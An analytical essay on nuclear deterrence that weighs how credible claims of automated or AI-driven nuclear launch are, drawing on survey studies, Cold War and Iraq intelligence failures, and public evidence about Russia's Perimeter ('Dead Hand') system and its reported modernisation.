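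As a rough estimate, suppose people see a one-in-four chance that the claim of automation is true, and otherwise treat the threat as an ordinary explicit one. The perceived chance of nuclear use would then rise by an average of about 3 points instead of 12.3. For the MPs the rise would be close to zero, and the nine-point fall in willingness to cross the line would shrink to about two. Real reactions may not be proportional to belief, especially if uncertainty itself frightens people.

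Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a claim can work without being fully believed, because a reasonable chance that it is true might be enough to make a state consider backing down. This may be right, but their surveys do not show it, because they never varied how likely the claim was to be true. A better test would give one group the announcement alone, a second the announcement with a sceptical intelligence assessment, and a third the announcement with confirmation that it is true.

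Officials hearing a real boast would have some reasons to doubt it. Leaders dislike giving up personal control over their most important decisions, and they know that warning systems have produced false alarms. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that AI's added risks may also make decision-makers more cautious about where they use it. But officials would also have reasons to take the boast seriously. Schwartz and Horowitz think that recent progress in AI makes the technical claim easy to believe, and that rivals may find the political claim more plausible if the government is losing a war or is an autocracy known to distrust its own generals. The political claim is less plausible in a low-stakes dispute, because few leaders would run such a risk for a small gain.

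The scenario also differs from automatic retaliation as most people understand it, because Putin threatens to use nuclear weapons first, against a conventional intervention, whereas a second-strike system would respond to a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz think the effect might extend to longer-term deterrence outside a crisis, but leave that for future research. The automated version also mentions artificial intelligence, which many people associate with films about machines that start wars. Part of the effect may come from that association, and a boast about an old rule-based system might not produce it. All three samples, including the MPs, were British, whereas Russia or China would most want to deter American officials.

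### What a boast costs, and how strong the temptation is

In Schwartz and Horowitz's Study 1, people felt more threatened by Russia after reading either explicit nuclear threat than after reading the ambiguous one. They were also more willing to raise defence spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. A government that makes explicit threats may therefore face a better-armed opponent later.

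The researchers had predicted that automation would make this reaction stronger, but they found no significant difference between the automated and human-controlled threats. They suspect that any explicit threat alarmed people so much that automation could add little. If so, a government that has already decided to threaten nuclear use openly causes little more public alarm by claiming that a machine will carry out the threat. A government that would otherwise have stayed vague also has to reckon with the alarm caused by the explicit threat itself. Timing also favours the boast, because any gain in credibility comes during the crisis, while rearmament takes years. A leader who fears defeat next month may not care much about British defence budgets in five years.

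Fear of accidents is harder to classify as an advantage or a disadvantage. It may frighten a rival into backing down, but it may also lead the rival to prepare an attack on the launch system or its computers. It may also turn the state's own officials and public against building the system. It restrains a government less if the system is a bluff, because there is no machine to misfire. A bluffing government still risks a rival's overreaction, and it could be punished for something it has not built. Schwartz and Horowitz, for example, propose that states announce economic sanctions against anyone their intelligence services find developing automated launch.

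Schwartz and Horowitz also note that a government caught bluffing will find it harder to get others to believe its later claims. But a false claim is hard to expose, and a government can reduce the risk further by hinting. They compare this to American ambiguity over Taiwan, which leaves rivals uncertain without committing Washington to a plain statement. A hint that an automatic system might exist is hard to disprove and should cause less alarm than an announcement that it is switched on.

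States therefore have an incentive to exaggerate, though the evidence does not show that exaggerating is very effective. Even confirmed automation did not make MPs think nuclear use more likely, and an unconfirmed claim would be less convincing. The incentive comes more from how easy the claim is to make than from how much a state gains by it. It should be strongest for a government that fears a decapitation strike or is losing a conventional war. Such a government might well boast of a system it doesn't have, though the same fears could also lead it to build one.

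## What happened when earlier boasts and ambiguities could be checked against the facts?

In three well-documented cases, outsiders eventually learned the truth about weapons that a government had boasted about, been vague about or planned to misrepresent. None of the cases concerns automatic launch, but they show how experienced analysts handled unreliable evidence and what it took to correct their mistakes.

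| | Soviet missiles, 1957–61 | Iraqi weapons before 2003 | American missile-defence test, 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim or silence | The Soviet Union was mass-producing intercontinental missiles | Iraq denied having banned weapons but never fully accounted for them | An interceptor had hit a mock warhead in space |
| Intended audience | Western governments | The UN for the denial; Iran for the doubt, according to American investigators | Congress and the public; Moscow for an earlier deception plan |
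| Inference drawn | The Soviets would have 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 | Iraq still had the weapons | At first, that the interceptor worked; in 1993, that the Army had faked the hit |
| Truth | They had four | Iraq had no stockpiles | The hit was real, but the Army had made the target easier to detect |
| Evidence that corrected the error | Satellite photographs and a Soviet officer who spied for the West | Searches and interviews after the invasion | Test data and official records |

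### Khrushchev's intercontinental missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced the successful flight of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks the Soviet Union launched the first two artificial satellites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, used these real achievements to claim much more. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and said he meant only "to make clear the real situation". He also boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", as Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts. *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965), a study for the RAND Corporation, describes a Soviet attempt to deceive the West by exploiting strategic weapons politically, and contrasts what Soviet leaders threatened to do with what they could have done.

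American analysts took the claim seriously. *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), reports that two of the agency's papers in the first half of 1959 accepted as fact that mass production had begun. In February 1960 the American intelligence agencies jointly projected how many launchers the Soviets would have, basing the low end of the range on the output of one missile factory and the high end on the output of two. The second column of the table gives the numbers that analysts established later in the 1960s.

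| Date | Actual launchers | Joint projection | Air Force projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Even the low end of the joint projection for mid-1961 was 35 times too high. Parkinson and Potter trace the error mainly to Soviet missile tests. The Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, and analysts assumed that they would also deploy it widely, but Soviet leaders had decided to deploy very few. The SS-6 was huge, needed a lot of support equipment and used a fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. Khrushchev's boast made a large force sound plausible, but nobody can say how much of the error it caused.

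Khrushchev's claim may have been partly true. In *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, an annex to the joint estimate of June 1961, CIA analysts still thought a Soviet factory had probably begun making operational missiles in early 1959, although they couldn't identify the factory. A factory can start production without filling many launch sites, and it was Western readers who inferred launchers from factories.

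Secrecy made the boast hard to check. Soviet officials refused to name test ranges that Western newspapers named routinely, moved missile equipment at night, and used special addresses to hide where missile personnel were stationed. The force they were hiding was small, but an observer could reasonably have taken these precautions as a sign that it was large.

The same secrecy made it hard to interpret the missing launch sites. By April 1960 an interagency group had examined about 95 suspected locations and confirmed only one, the test range. CIA analysts reasoned that a large programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers and leave many traces, so the lack of traces counted against it. Air Force intelligence officers replied that American spies and sensors were missing the evidence. In June 1961 the agencies still had not ruled out either explanation.

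They disagreed about how much it meant that American cameras had not found a large force. This was strong evidence that no such force existed if the cameras would almost certainly have found one, but weak evidence if they had covered only a small part of the country. U-2 spy planes had left large areas unphotographed, and their flights over the Soviet Union ended when the Soviets shot one down on 1 May 1960.

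Some of the pressure for high estimates came from inside the American government. The joint estimate of August 1960 had 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say served the short-term interests of the individual services. The Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have 700 ICBMs by mid-1963, while the Army and Navy expected 200. The actual number of launchers was less than half the lower figure. Outsiders reading American estimates of Russian or Chinese forces therefore have to consider the estimators' interests as well as those of Moscow or Beijing.

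Two new sources settled the question. Reconnaissance satellites began returning usable film in August 1960, and by the following summer their photographs had shown two ICBM complexes. Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, told his American and British handlers in spring 1961 that the "missile gap" was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a tremendous ICBM programme when almost nothing existed. Penkovsky also handed over thousands of pages of secret documents. Parkinson and Potter judge that his testimony would not have been enough alone, but it gave tentative support to an argument most analysts had thought almost heretical.

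On 21 September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. In the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), they wrote that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength". The new range was still higher than the later count of four, though launchers at the test range may have been counted differently in the two figures.

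The head of Air Force intelligence still disagreed and thought the Soviets probably had about 50 launchers. One of his four reasons, recorded in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), was that their "current aggressive foreign policy" indicated a substantial ICBM force. But a government bluffing about its missiles, as the Soviets were, might behave just as aggressively as one that had many.

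Dismissing Soviet claims altogether in 1961 would also have been a mistake. The September estimate credited the Soviets with 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe, so Soviet claims of greatly increased striking power had a real basis. The ICBMs came later, as Penkovsky had warned when he said that the Soviet economy was working towards a large force. In an estimate that the State Department has since published, American analysts put the number of operational ICBM launchers in mid-1964 at 205 to 235. The 1961 finding that Khrushchev was bluffing was therefore badly out of date within three years.

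According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Khrushchev was deeply worried about the Soviet disadvantage and tried to correct it in 1962 by secretly placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The weakness behind his boasts also gave him a reason to build what he had claimed to have.

### Iraq's unexplained weapons

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and sent inspectors to confirm that it had. Iraq obstructed them for years. In autumn 2002 it declared to the UN that it had disarmed, but the historian Cole (2004) points out in *WMD Myth Meant to Deter Iran* that the paperwork did not explain exactly how Iraq had destroyed all its chemical weapons. The declaration strengthened the American case for war.

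After the 2003 invasion, the United States and Britain sent the Iraq Survey Group to find the weapons. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research organisation, says the group had more than 1,200 experts and access to any site in occupied Iraq. They found remnants of old programmes but no weapons. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, had reported in February 2003 that there was no evidence Iraq still had any.

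The group's 2004 report tries to explain why Saddam Hussein, Iraq's leader, left so much doubt about his weapons. Its chapter *Regime Strategic Intent* describes his belief that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian ground offensives in the 1980s war. He also believed that his weapons had deterred the American-led coalition from advancing beyond the liberation of Kuwait in 1991. According to RFE/RL, Charles Duelfer, who led the group when it reported, concluded that Saddam had been deliberately ambiguous mainly to deter Iran. On this account, Saddam needed the Security Council to believe that he had disarmed so that it would end UN sanctions, but he wanted Iran to suspect that he had not.

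Western governments acted on that doubt, though they were not its main audience. Duelfer said that American analysts had few sources inside Iraq and lacked "ground truth" (PBS NewsHour, *Iraq Report Shows Saddam Had No WMD*, 2004). They knew that Iraq had used chemical weapons and could see that it was hiding things, so most concluded that it was hiding weapons.

Sources disagree about how much of the error deliberate ambiguity explains. *No WMD, but Hussein's threat clear*, an opinion article in the Christian Science Monitor, partly blames Saddam's "clever shell game". That explanation is convenient for the governments that went to war, because it attributes their mistake to skilful deception. The evidence for it is also weakened by the investigators' partial reliance on interviews with Saddam and his officials after their capture, when they had reasons to present themselves favourably.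 In one interview Saddam said he had not used chemical weapons against the coalition in 1991 because he would have lost all his supporters. Cole notes that he may have been lying about his motives, since the United States had threatened to remove him if he used them.

A rival explanation for the obstruction is that Saddam feared for his life. In the late 1990s, inspectors trying to find out how Iraq hid its weapons investigated the security services responsible, which also protected Saddam from coups and assassination. He could have had a strong reason to keep foreigners away from those services even if he had no weapons and wasn't thinking about Iran.

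Iraq's obstruction and the gaps in its records fit both explanations. They also fit a third, that officials had destroyed weapons without keeping proper records and could no longer prove they had done so, and they fit the Western agencies' belief that Iraq still had weapons. Because Saddam had so many possible reasons to obstruct inspectors, the obstruction was weaker evidence of weapons than it seemed.

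Better evidence would separate the motives. Obstruction that was worst around palaces and security offices would suggest that Saddam mainly wanted to protect himself, while hints planted where Iranian officials would notice them would suggest that he mainly wanted to frighten Iran. His formal denial in 2002 fits poorly with a policy of putting Iran's doubt first, although he may have hoped that Iran would disbelieve it. The Survey Group's account gives good grounds for thinking that Saddam valued Iran's uncertainty, but weaker grounds for thinking that this was his main reason for obstructing inspectors.

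The investigators also found that until late 2002 many senior Iraqi officers were unsure whether Iraq had such weapons. A Western agency that had recruited an Iraqi general might therefore have received a sincere report of weapons that did not exist. An honest source inside a secretive state may know only what the leadership wants its officers to believe. Penkovsky was more useful partly because he brought documents, which analysts could compare with other evidence.

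### The missile-defence test of 1984

The third case involves an American deception plan. In the Homing Overlay Experiment, the US Army tested whether an interceptor could find a warhead with an infrared sensor and destroy it by colliding with it. *Ballistic Missile Defense*, a 1994 report by Spencer, Walter and colleagues for the General Accounting Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, examined the experiment's four flights in 1983 and 1984. In each flight, the Army launched a target from California and an interceptor from Kwajalein in the Pacific. The Army reported that the fourth interceptor had hit its target, which helped the case for President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence programme known as Star Wars.

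In August 1993 the New York Times quoted four unnamed former officials who said the fourth test was a fraud. According to The Independent's summary of the story, the Army had secretly fitted both missiles with radio beacons to guarantee that they would meet. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says* reported the officials as saying that the aim was to mislead Moscow, but that the false information had also reached Congress. They also claimed the deception had helped persuade the Soviet Union to spend tens of billions of dollars on countermeasures.

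Many people immediately believed the claims of rigging. Within days, Tirman (1993), a long-standing critic of the programme, declared in an opinion article, *A Big Hoax to Match a Big Lie*, that "the hoaxes worked". *SDI* (1993), an article in Arms Control Today, also treated the rigging as established. Aviation Week (1993) reported that Army officials strenuously denied it but acknowledged that some of what they had done could be misconstrued. *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test*, an early sceptical article in the Christian Science Monitor, argued that only a congressional investigation could clarify the matter.

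The GAO found that the deception plan was real, but that the Army had not used it in the fourth test. The plan was to make near misses in the first two flights look like hits. According to the European Stars and Stripes (1994), the Army put explosives on the target so that it would blow up even if the interceptor missed. The interceptors missed by too much to fool anyone. The Defense Department dropped the plan before the third flight, although some of the equipment remained on the target.

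GAO concluded that in the fourth flight the interceptor found the target with its own infrared sensor, without a homing beacon, and destroyed the target by colliding with it. But the Army had made the target easier for an infrared sensor to see, and the Defense Department never told Congress about this or about the earlier deception plan. The investigators considered the change reasonable because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would work, and they found that the department had not misrepresented the interceptor's performance. Senator David Pryor, who had requested the investigation, still thought the changes to the target were part of a pattern of deception.

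His suspicion is understandable. The Army had made the target easier to see, so the hit was weaker evidence that the interceptor could hit a Soviet warhead, and Congress did not have the information to judge how much weaker. But the Army had not faked the collision. The people who believed it had were right to distrust the programme, since some of its officials had planned to deceive Moscow, but they wrongly assumed that because the government had planned one deception, it must also be lying about the collision.

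It is also unclear whether the plan ever influenced Soviet leaders. The fake explosions could not have been convincing after such wide misses, and the figure of tens of billions of dollars comes from the same unnamed officials whose account of the fourth test proved false.

### Why the cases give no rate of bluffing

These three cases are far too few to support a general conclusion, such as that governments usually exaggerate. They are also not a random sample. They are well known because each led to a public controversy and because investigators later gained unusual access. The United States occupied Iraq and questioned its leaders, Congress could order an inquiry into an American test, and the CIA eventually released its files on the missile gap.

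This selection favours errors. Officials investigate why they believed something false, but rarely why they believed an accurate boast. The Soviet missiles aimed at Europe were real, but they are much less prominent in the history of Khrushchev's bluff than the ICBMs he did not have. The selection also leaves out false claims that nobody has exposed. Russia's record includes Perimeter, a real system that the Soviet Union kept secret, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo whose announcement many outsiders at first doubted. Estimating how often governments bluff would require a list of claims compiled before anyone knew which were true, with the outcome of each.

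A few cases can show that certain mistakes are possible. Capable analysts can believe a boast that is almost entirely false, take concealment as a sign of strength when it hides weakness, and miss a message meant for somebody else. Critics can also expose a real deception plan and then wrongly reject a true claim.

The kind of evidence that resolved the three cases would be harder to obtain for automatic launch. An informant like Penkovsky might know whether an officer has to take the final step in a launch. But satellite photographs helped American analysts confirm what Penkovsky told them about missiles, and no photograph could confirm a report about who makes the launch decision.

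## What has Russia said about Perimeter, and what do its statements establish?

Several people who designed or ran Perimeter, the Soviet backup command system often called Dead Hand, later described it to foreigners. They agree about most of the machinery but disagree about whether a person has to act before the missiles launch.

### From the first alarm to the command rockets

One of these informants was Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel. West Hawaii Today (2012) credits him with perfecting a "partially automatic" system that began combat duty in 1985. He later explained its purpose to Thompson (2009), a journalist writing for the magazine Wired. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and on American officials who corroborated key details. A more cautious description comes from Pavel Podvig, a specialist in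 Russian nuclear forces, in *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of his book *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2001). Together their accounts give roughly this sequence:

1. In a crisis, the leadership or the General Staff switches the system on. In Blair's account the General Staff does so by sending a "fail deadly" message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contains part of the unlock codes that normally stop lower ranks from launching missiles on their own.
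2. Sensors watch for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, for example by recording seismic shocks.
3. The equipment checks whether it can still reach the General Staff. According to Thompson's article, which IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* quotes, the system shuts down if the link works and no further signs of attack arrive within a set time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour. Living officials could then order any counterattack themselves.
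4. If the link is dead, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker. That might be a senior minister or a junior officer of 25.
5. If the person on duty gives the order, command rockets take off. They carry radio transmitters and spend 20 to 50 minutes broadcasting launch orders and codes to the missile bases below. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their own crews.

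The Soviet military rehearsed the last step on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. Blair's informants told him that the first was a command rocket, which received its order by radio from the station near Moscow and relayed it from space to the second missile, in Kazakhstan. The second missile then flew to a test range in Kamchatka. The exercise is good evidence that the Soviet Union had automated transmission. It shows little about the launch decision, because the General Staff had switched the system on at the start.

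Writers also use the name Perimeter for different things. In Thompson's account, it covers the sensors, the contact check and the bunker. Podvig uses it only for the rockets and their command post, and treats the rest as part of the wider command system. In Podvig's chapter, a command centre can order retaliation without the supreme commander only if he has authorised this kind of retaliation in advance, the centre's equipment confirms that it has lost contact with him, and detectors have recorded nuclear explosions on national territory. The centre can then launch with its own codes. This arrangement combines pre-delegation with sensor checks, and still requires people at the command centre to act.

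### Did anyone remove the officer in the bunker?

Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet missile forces, made the clearest claim that a launch would require no human action. In December 1992 he told an American interviewer that a system called Dead Hand was in place and would launch every remaining missile automatically, even if all the command centres and leaders were gone. He said a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger it, so there was "no need for anyone to push a button". When the interviewer asked about earthquakes, Korobushin said the system was off and would be activated only in a crisis.

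*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), presents Korobushin's remarks as a summary from notes, not a transcript. The summary moves between "we have a system in place" and what "would have" triggered it, so it is unclear whether he was describing a working system or a design. He was answering a question about an American nuclear targeting directive, which he said "would have been futile" against such a system. He was well placed to know the facts, but he was talking to Americans and had some reason to impress them.

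An internal Soviet document, however, suggests that full automation was still only a proposal in 1985. That year Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained in writing that planners had paid too little attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system". He added that top commanders would activate it in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". Podvig (2006) published the passage in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* and concluded that the Soviet Union never built such a system.

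Perimeter went on duty in 1985, the year Belyakov wrote his memorandum. If it had already been fully automatic, a man in his position would have had little reason to complain that full automation was being neglected. He was writing for colleagues, with no foreign readers to frighten, so his memorandum is better evidence than anything Russian officials have since said in public. But it is only one document, and it cannot show what engineers added later.

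Podvig's chapter explains how the confusion may have started. In an early design, leaders could activate the system at the first signs of an attack, which started a timer, and the command rockets would launch by themselves unless someone stopped the system within a certain period. The planners rejected this design because they feared that the process might be impossible to stop. "By all indications," Podvig writes, the Soviet Union never deployed it. He leaves open the possibility that the guaranteed-launch function was reserved for a superhardened command centre, such as the one being built inside Yamantau Mountain.

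Blair called the system a "doomsday machine" that would launch missiles automatically. But he also wrote that a small team had to be present "to carry out certain mechanical procedures", with everything else automated. He did not say whether members of the team could refuse. The system is semi-automatic if one of them has to turn a key, but not if they only keep the generators running. When a reader quoted Blair's later work against Podvig in 2006, Podvig replied that Blair had mixed up two matters. He agreed that missiles could leave their silos with no action by local crews, but said this had little or nothing to do with an automatic decision to retaliate.

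Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired Russian colonel, sided with Korobushin in the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda. He wrote that the system assessed the situation and made decisions independently, and that Russia took it off combat duty in June 1995 at American insistence. *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* and an older post on the same blog present his article alongside other Russian accounts.

| Account | Last human act before launch | Basis |
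|---|---|---|
| Korobushin | Someone switches the system on | Interviewer's notes from 1992 |
| Blair | A small team performs "mechanical procedures" | Interviews with designers and operators |
| Yarynich | A duty officer in the bunker decides | Conversations with Thompson |
| Podvig | A person at a command post orders the rockets to launch | Open literature, including Blair and Yarynich |
| Timoshenko | None mentioned | Unstated |

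Podvig says in an endnote that almost no information about Russian command and control is available, and he names Blair and Yarynich among his main sources, so his account does not independently confirm theirs. Still, the Soviet version of 1985 probably needed a person to carry out the last step. Belyakov's complaint and Yarynich's description both fit such a system, and Korobushin's claim is the only specific testimony against it from a senior insider.

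### Why Moscow told nobody

The Soviet Union did not announce Perimeter to the United States, the country it was supposed to deter. *Soviet Doomsday Machine*, Infowarrior's copy of Thompson's article, reports that as late as 2009 Russian officials would not discuss the system and former senior State Department and White House officials said they had never heard of it. By the logic of commitment, this secrecy was a serious mistake, because a threat deters only an adversary who knows about it. Belyakov's note about notifying the adversary shows that at least one Soviet official understood this.

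Yarynich explained the silence differently. On his account, Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders, so Washington did not need to know about it. Those leaders might have only minutes to decide whether an ambiguous radar signal was an attack or a flock of geese. With Perimeter they could switch the system on and wait, because retaliation would follow even if the attack was real and killed them. If nothing exploded, they could switch it off. "That is why we have the system," he told Thompson. "To avoid a tragic mistake." *Perimeter, again* reproduces a passage in which a second Russian source, Zheleznyakov, said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads".

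The explanation makes sense because it is much easier to confirm an explosion on one's own territory than a launch on another continent. But it comes from people looking back decades later, including Yarynich, who helped build the system. Secrecy also protected the radio station and the rockets from attack, and that alone would have been enough reason to keep the system secret.

Korobushin said in his interview that the main aim of the missile forces was to launch as soon as sensors detected an American attack. Satellites would detect it about 30 minutes before impact, and radar would confirm it about 14 minutes before. An order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site, so leaders could spend more than ten minutes deciding and still fire in time. He concluded that the Soviet Union had prepared only for launch on warning. If he was right, the generals did not plan to wait for an attack to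 land before firing, although Perimeter may still have made waiting easier for a political leader who wanted to.

Moscow developed and tested Perimeter in secret, which it would have had no reason to do if it were bluffing, so Perimeter almost certainly began as a real system. Any use of it as a public threat came later.

### What Russians have said in public since 1993

Blair, an American, made the first widely noticed disclosure of Perimeter in the New York Times in October 1993. He used it to argue that the United States and Russia should take their missiles off hair-trigger alert. The Roanoke Times (1993) reported that American intelligence analysts thought such a system unlikely but possible, and that some doubted Blair's report because no available evidence supported it. Robert Gates, who had recently led the CIA, said his instinct was that the Russians "wouldn't do that", but that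 earlier surprises were a reason to be cautious about ruling it out. The system did exist, though the doubters may have been right to question whether a machine would make the decision.

Since then Russian officials and retired officers have made a handful of public statements, usually while Moscow and Washington were arguing about something else.

| Date | Speaker | Audience | Dispute of the day | What outsiders could check |
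|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Sergei Karakaev, commander of the missile forces | Readers of Komsomolskaya Pravda | American missile defences in Europe | Command rockets |
| November 2018 | Viktor Yesin, retired general | Readers of the weekly Zvezda | The INF Treaty, which banned medium-range missiles | Very little |
| December 2019 | Aleksei Krivoruchko, deputy defence minister | Readers of the military newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda | The future of arms control after the INF Treaty | New command rockets due by 2025 |
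| November 2020 | President Vladimir Putin | Defence officials, then the public | The expiry of New START, which limited long-range nuclear forces | A hardened command post |
| July 2025 | Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of the Security Council | Telegram readers and Donald Trump | The war in Ukraine | Nothing |

Karakaev's statement carries the most authority, because he commanded the force that would use the system. Adevărul's *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei* prints it in Romanian translation. Karakaev said that Perimeter still existed and was on combat duty, and that if Russia needed to retaliate and could not get an order to some of its launchers, Perimeter's rockets could deliver it. He was describing how an order would be transmitted. He assumed there would be one and did not say who would give it. He also did not claim that the system was automatic, though such a claim could have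 frightened foreigners. This is slight evidence against an automatic system, or perhaps only evidence that he was careful.

His words also conflict with Timoshenko's claim that the system went off duty in 1995, unless Russia restored it in between. Treaty data are easier to verify than an interview because they go to a rival with the means to check them. Russia and the United States exchanged data on missile deployments under their arms-control agreements. *Денят на Страшния съд*, an article on the Bulgarian site Actualno, reports that these data showed outsiders that an older generation of mobile command rockets, called Sirena, belonged to a regiment near Yurya in the Kirov region.

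Yesin was chief of the missile forces' main staff from 1994 to 1996, so he would have known the system well, but he was not speaking in an official capacity in 2018. "The 'Perimeter' system is functioning, and it is even improved," he said, in the Russian Defense Policy blog's English version. He gave no details of the improvement. The claim of improvement was not new, since Blair had written in 1993 that Russia was already spending heavily on modernising the system.

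Yesin's next remark made Perimeter sound weaker, which is unusual in a nuclear boast. He warned that by the time the system worked, Russia could launch only the few missiles that had survived the first strike. He was arguing that Russia would have to adopt a doctrine of pre-emptive attack if the United States deployed missiles in Europe, and a dependable backup would have undermined his case. His remark also bears on Yarynich's explanation, because leaders who expect few missiles to survive have less reason to wait when a warning is ambiguous. Viktor Murakhovskiy, another Russian military commentator, pointed out that the United States was a long way from any such deployment. In any case, leaders choose pre-emption before an attack, so Yesin's threat doesn't show whether Perimeter needs an operator.

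On 11 November 2020, Putin told military and industry officials that an "absolutely secure facility for controlling strategic nuclear forces" was "at the final stage of completion", according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Announces Nuclear Attack-Proof Command Post* (2020). He said its safety margin would be exceptionally high. His claim was about a building, whose construction would leave evidence. He did not mention Perimeter; the newspaper added the reference to Dead Hand at the end of its report.

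Medvedev wrote his "dead hand" post of 31 July 2025 after Trump shortened his deadline for Russia to make peace in Ukraine and told Medvedev to watch his words. Anyone who knew "dead hand" as Perimeter's nickname would have taken the post as a nuclear threat. Medvedev would have received briefings on nuclear command when he was president, but his post gives no specifics, so it adds nothing to the evidence about Perimeter.

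The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines into "appropriate regions", in case Medvedev's statements were more than words. He did not say whether the submarines carried nuclear weapons or were only nuclear-powered, and nobody outside the American government could confirm that any had moved. His reaction does not clearly show that the hint worked, because he did not give way and his own explanation suggests that he had not decided whether to take Medvedev seriously. The exchange shows that a hint about Perimeter can worsen a quarrel between leaders without giving either side any information about the system.

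### The mountain near Kytlym

In September 2026 journalists published much better evidence about the hardware. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), produced with The Sunday Times and the Russian investigative group Dossier Center, describes work on Object 1335, a command bunker inside a mountain near the village of Kytlym in the Urals. The journalists collected more than two million military procurement documents from a public database in 2024. From 2018 the Defence Ministry placed thousands of orders for the site, including about 22,000 tonnes of steel, more than 56,000 tonnes of cement and about 600 kilometres of cable. The documents mention at least 24 underground chambers. LB.ua's *Медіа* (2026) adds that in 2019 the site received cooling equipment with a capacity of about 5 megawatts, which the journalists think may serve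 communications and computing equipment.

Telegraf's *"Мертва рука" повертається* reports that Moscow probably let some signs of the work leak so that Western intelligence would notice them. That is possible for the spoil heaps, which any satellite can photograph, but it is harder to believe that Russia planted the documents, because a deception on this scale would have taken years and many people. Danwatch also says the Russian authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access to the database, and the orders include toilets, taps and reflective vests, according to Dima (2026), in *Rusia ar moderniza un buncăr nuclear secret din Urali*.

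La Nouvelle Tribune's *Bunker nucléaire de Poutine* (2026) reports that investigators connect Putin's 2020 remark to this site. If they are right, the project was real, and an outsider who dismissed his statement as bluster before negotiations would have been wrong about the most important part. He probably exaggerated how close the project was to completion, since purchases peaked in 2020 and 2021 and continued until at least 2024. But he may have meant that only the excavation was nearly finished, or he may have been referring to another bunker.

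The link between the bunker and Perimeter comes from the writings of Russian officers, as described in The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026). In 2022 V. G. Khalin, a retired major general, described work at Object 1335 to put Perimeter's automation system on experimental combat duty. In 2025 a Colonel Andreyev wrote that the site had gone on full combat duty in 2023. In 2026 Khalin said it had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

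Khalin's last statement is the most important Russian claim about the launch decision. He helped develop the original system, according to LB.ua, and worked on modernising it between 2005 and 2010. He was writing for Russian military readers, who are a less obvious target for intimidation than an American president. But the word "automatic" is ambiguous here, as it is in Blair's article. It could mean that software can decide to retaliate, or that missiles will launch from their silos without local crews once a person has given the order. Commanders may also keep a "technical capability" switched off.

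Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% probability that the system can launch without a human decision. If she thinks Khalin would be twice as likely to write that sentence about such a system as about one in which only transmission is automatic, her estimate rises to about 46%. If she thinks Russian officers use the word so loosely that he would have written the sentence either way, her estimate stays at 30%. The result depends on how missile officers use a common adjective, and a longer extract from Khalin's article might do more to settle that than another satellite photograph.

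Podvig accepts that Russia built the facility but denies that this revived Perimeter. "Nothing was ever deactivated," he told The Insider, and he repeats the point in the title of *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig 2026). He describes Perimeter as a backup communications system whose rockets launch only on a human order. His reasons are largely those he gave in 2001 and 2006, long before Russia finished the new installation. They are good evidence of what the Soviet Union deployed but weaker evidence of what Russia put on duty in 2023.

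The day after the investigation appeared, the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta published *Россия модернизировала систему ответного ядерного удара "Периметр"* (Esina, 2026), which says that software based on artificial intelligence decides when to launch the command rockets. Esina cites no source for this, and most of her article summarises the foreign reports or repeats old descriptions, including the timer that Podvig says the planners rejected. Although the state owns the newspaper, an unsourced claim in it is not an official disclosure. The Kremlin did not answer the investigators' questions.

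### Disputes or milestones?

The statements look like signals if they follow political disputes and more like reports if they follow technical milestones, but the record does not separate the two very well. Construction at Object 1335 lasted from 2018 to at least 2024, so the statements by Yesin, Krivoruchko and Putin all coincided with real work. But those years cover 7 of the 16 from 2011 to 2026. If the five statements had been made at random times, about two would have fallen in that period on average, so three is not surprising. Disputes with Washington were also so frequent that almost any date would have fallen near one.

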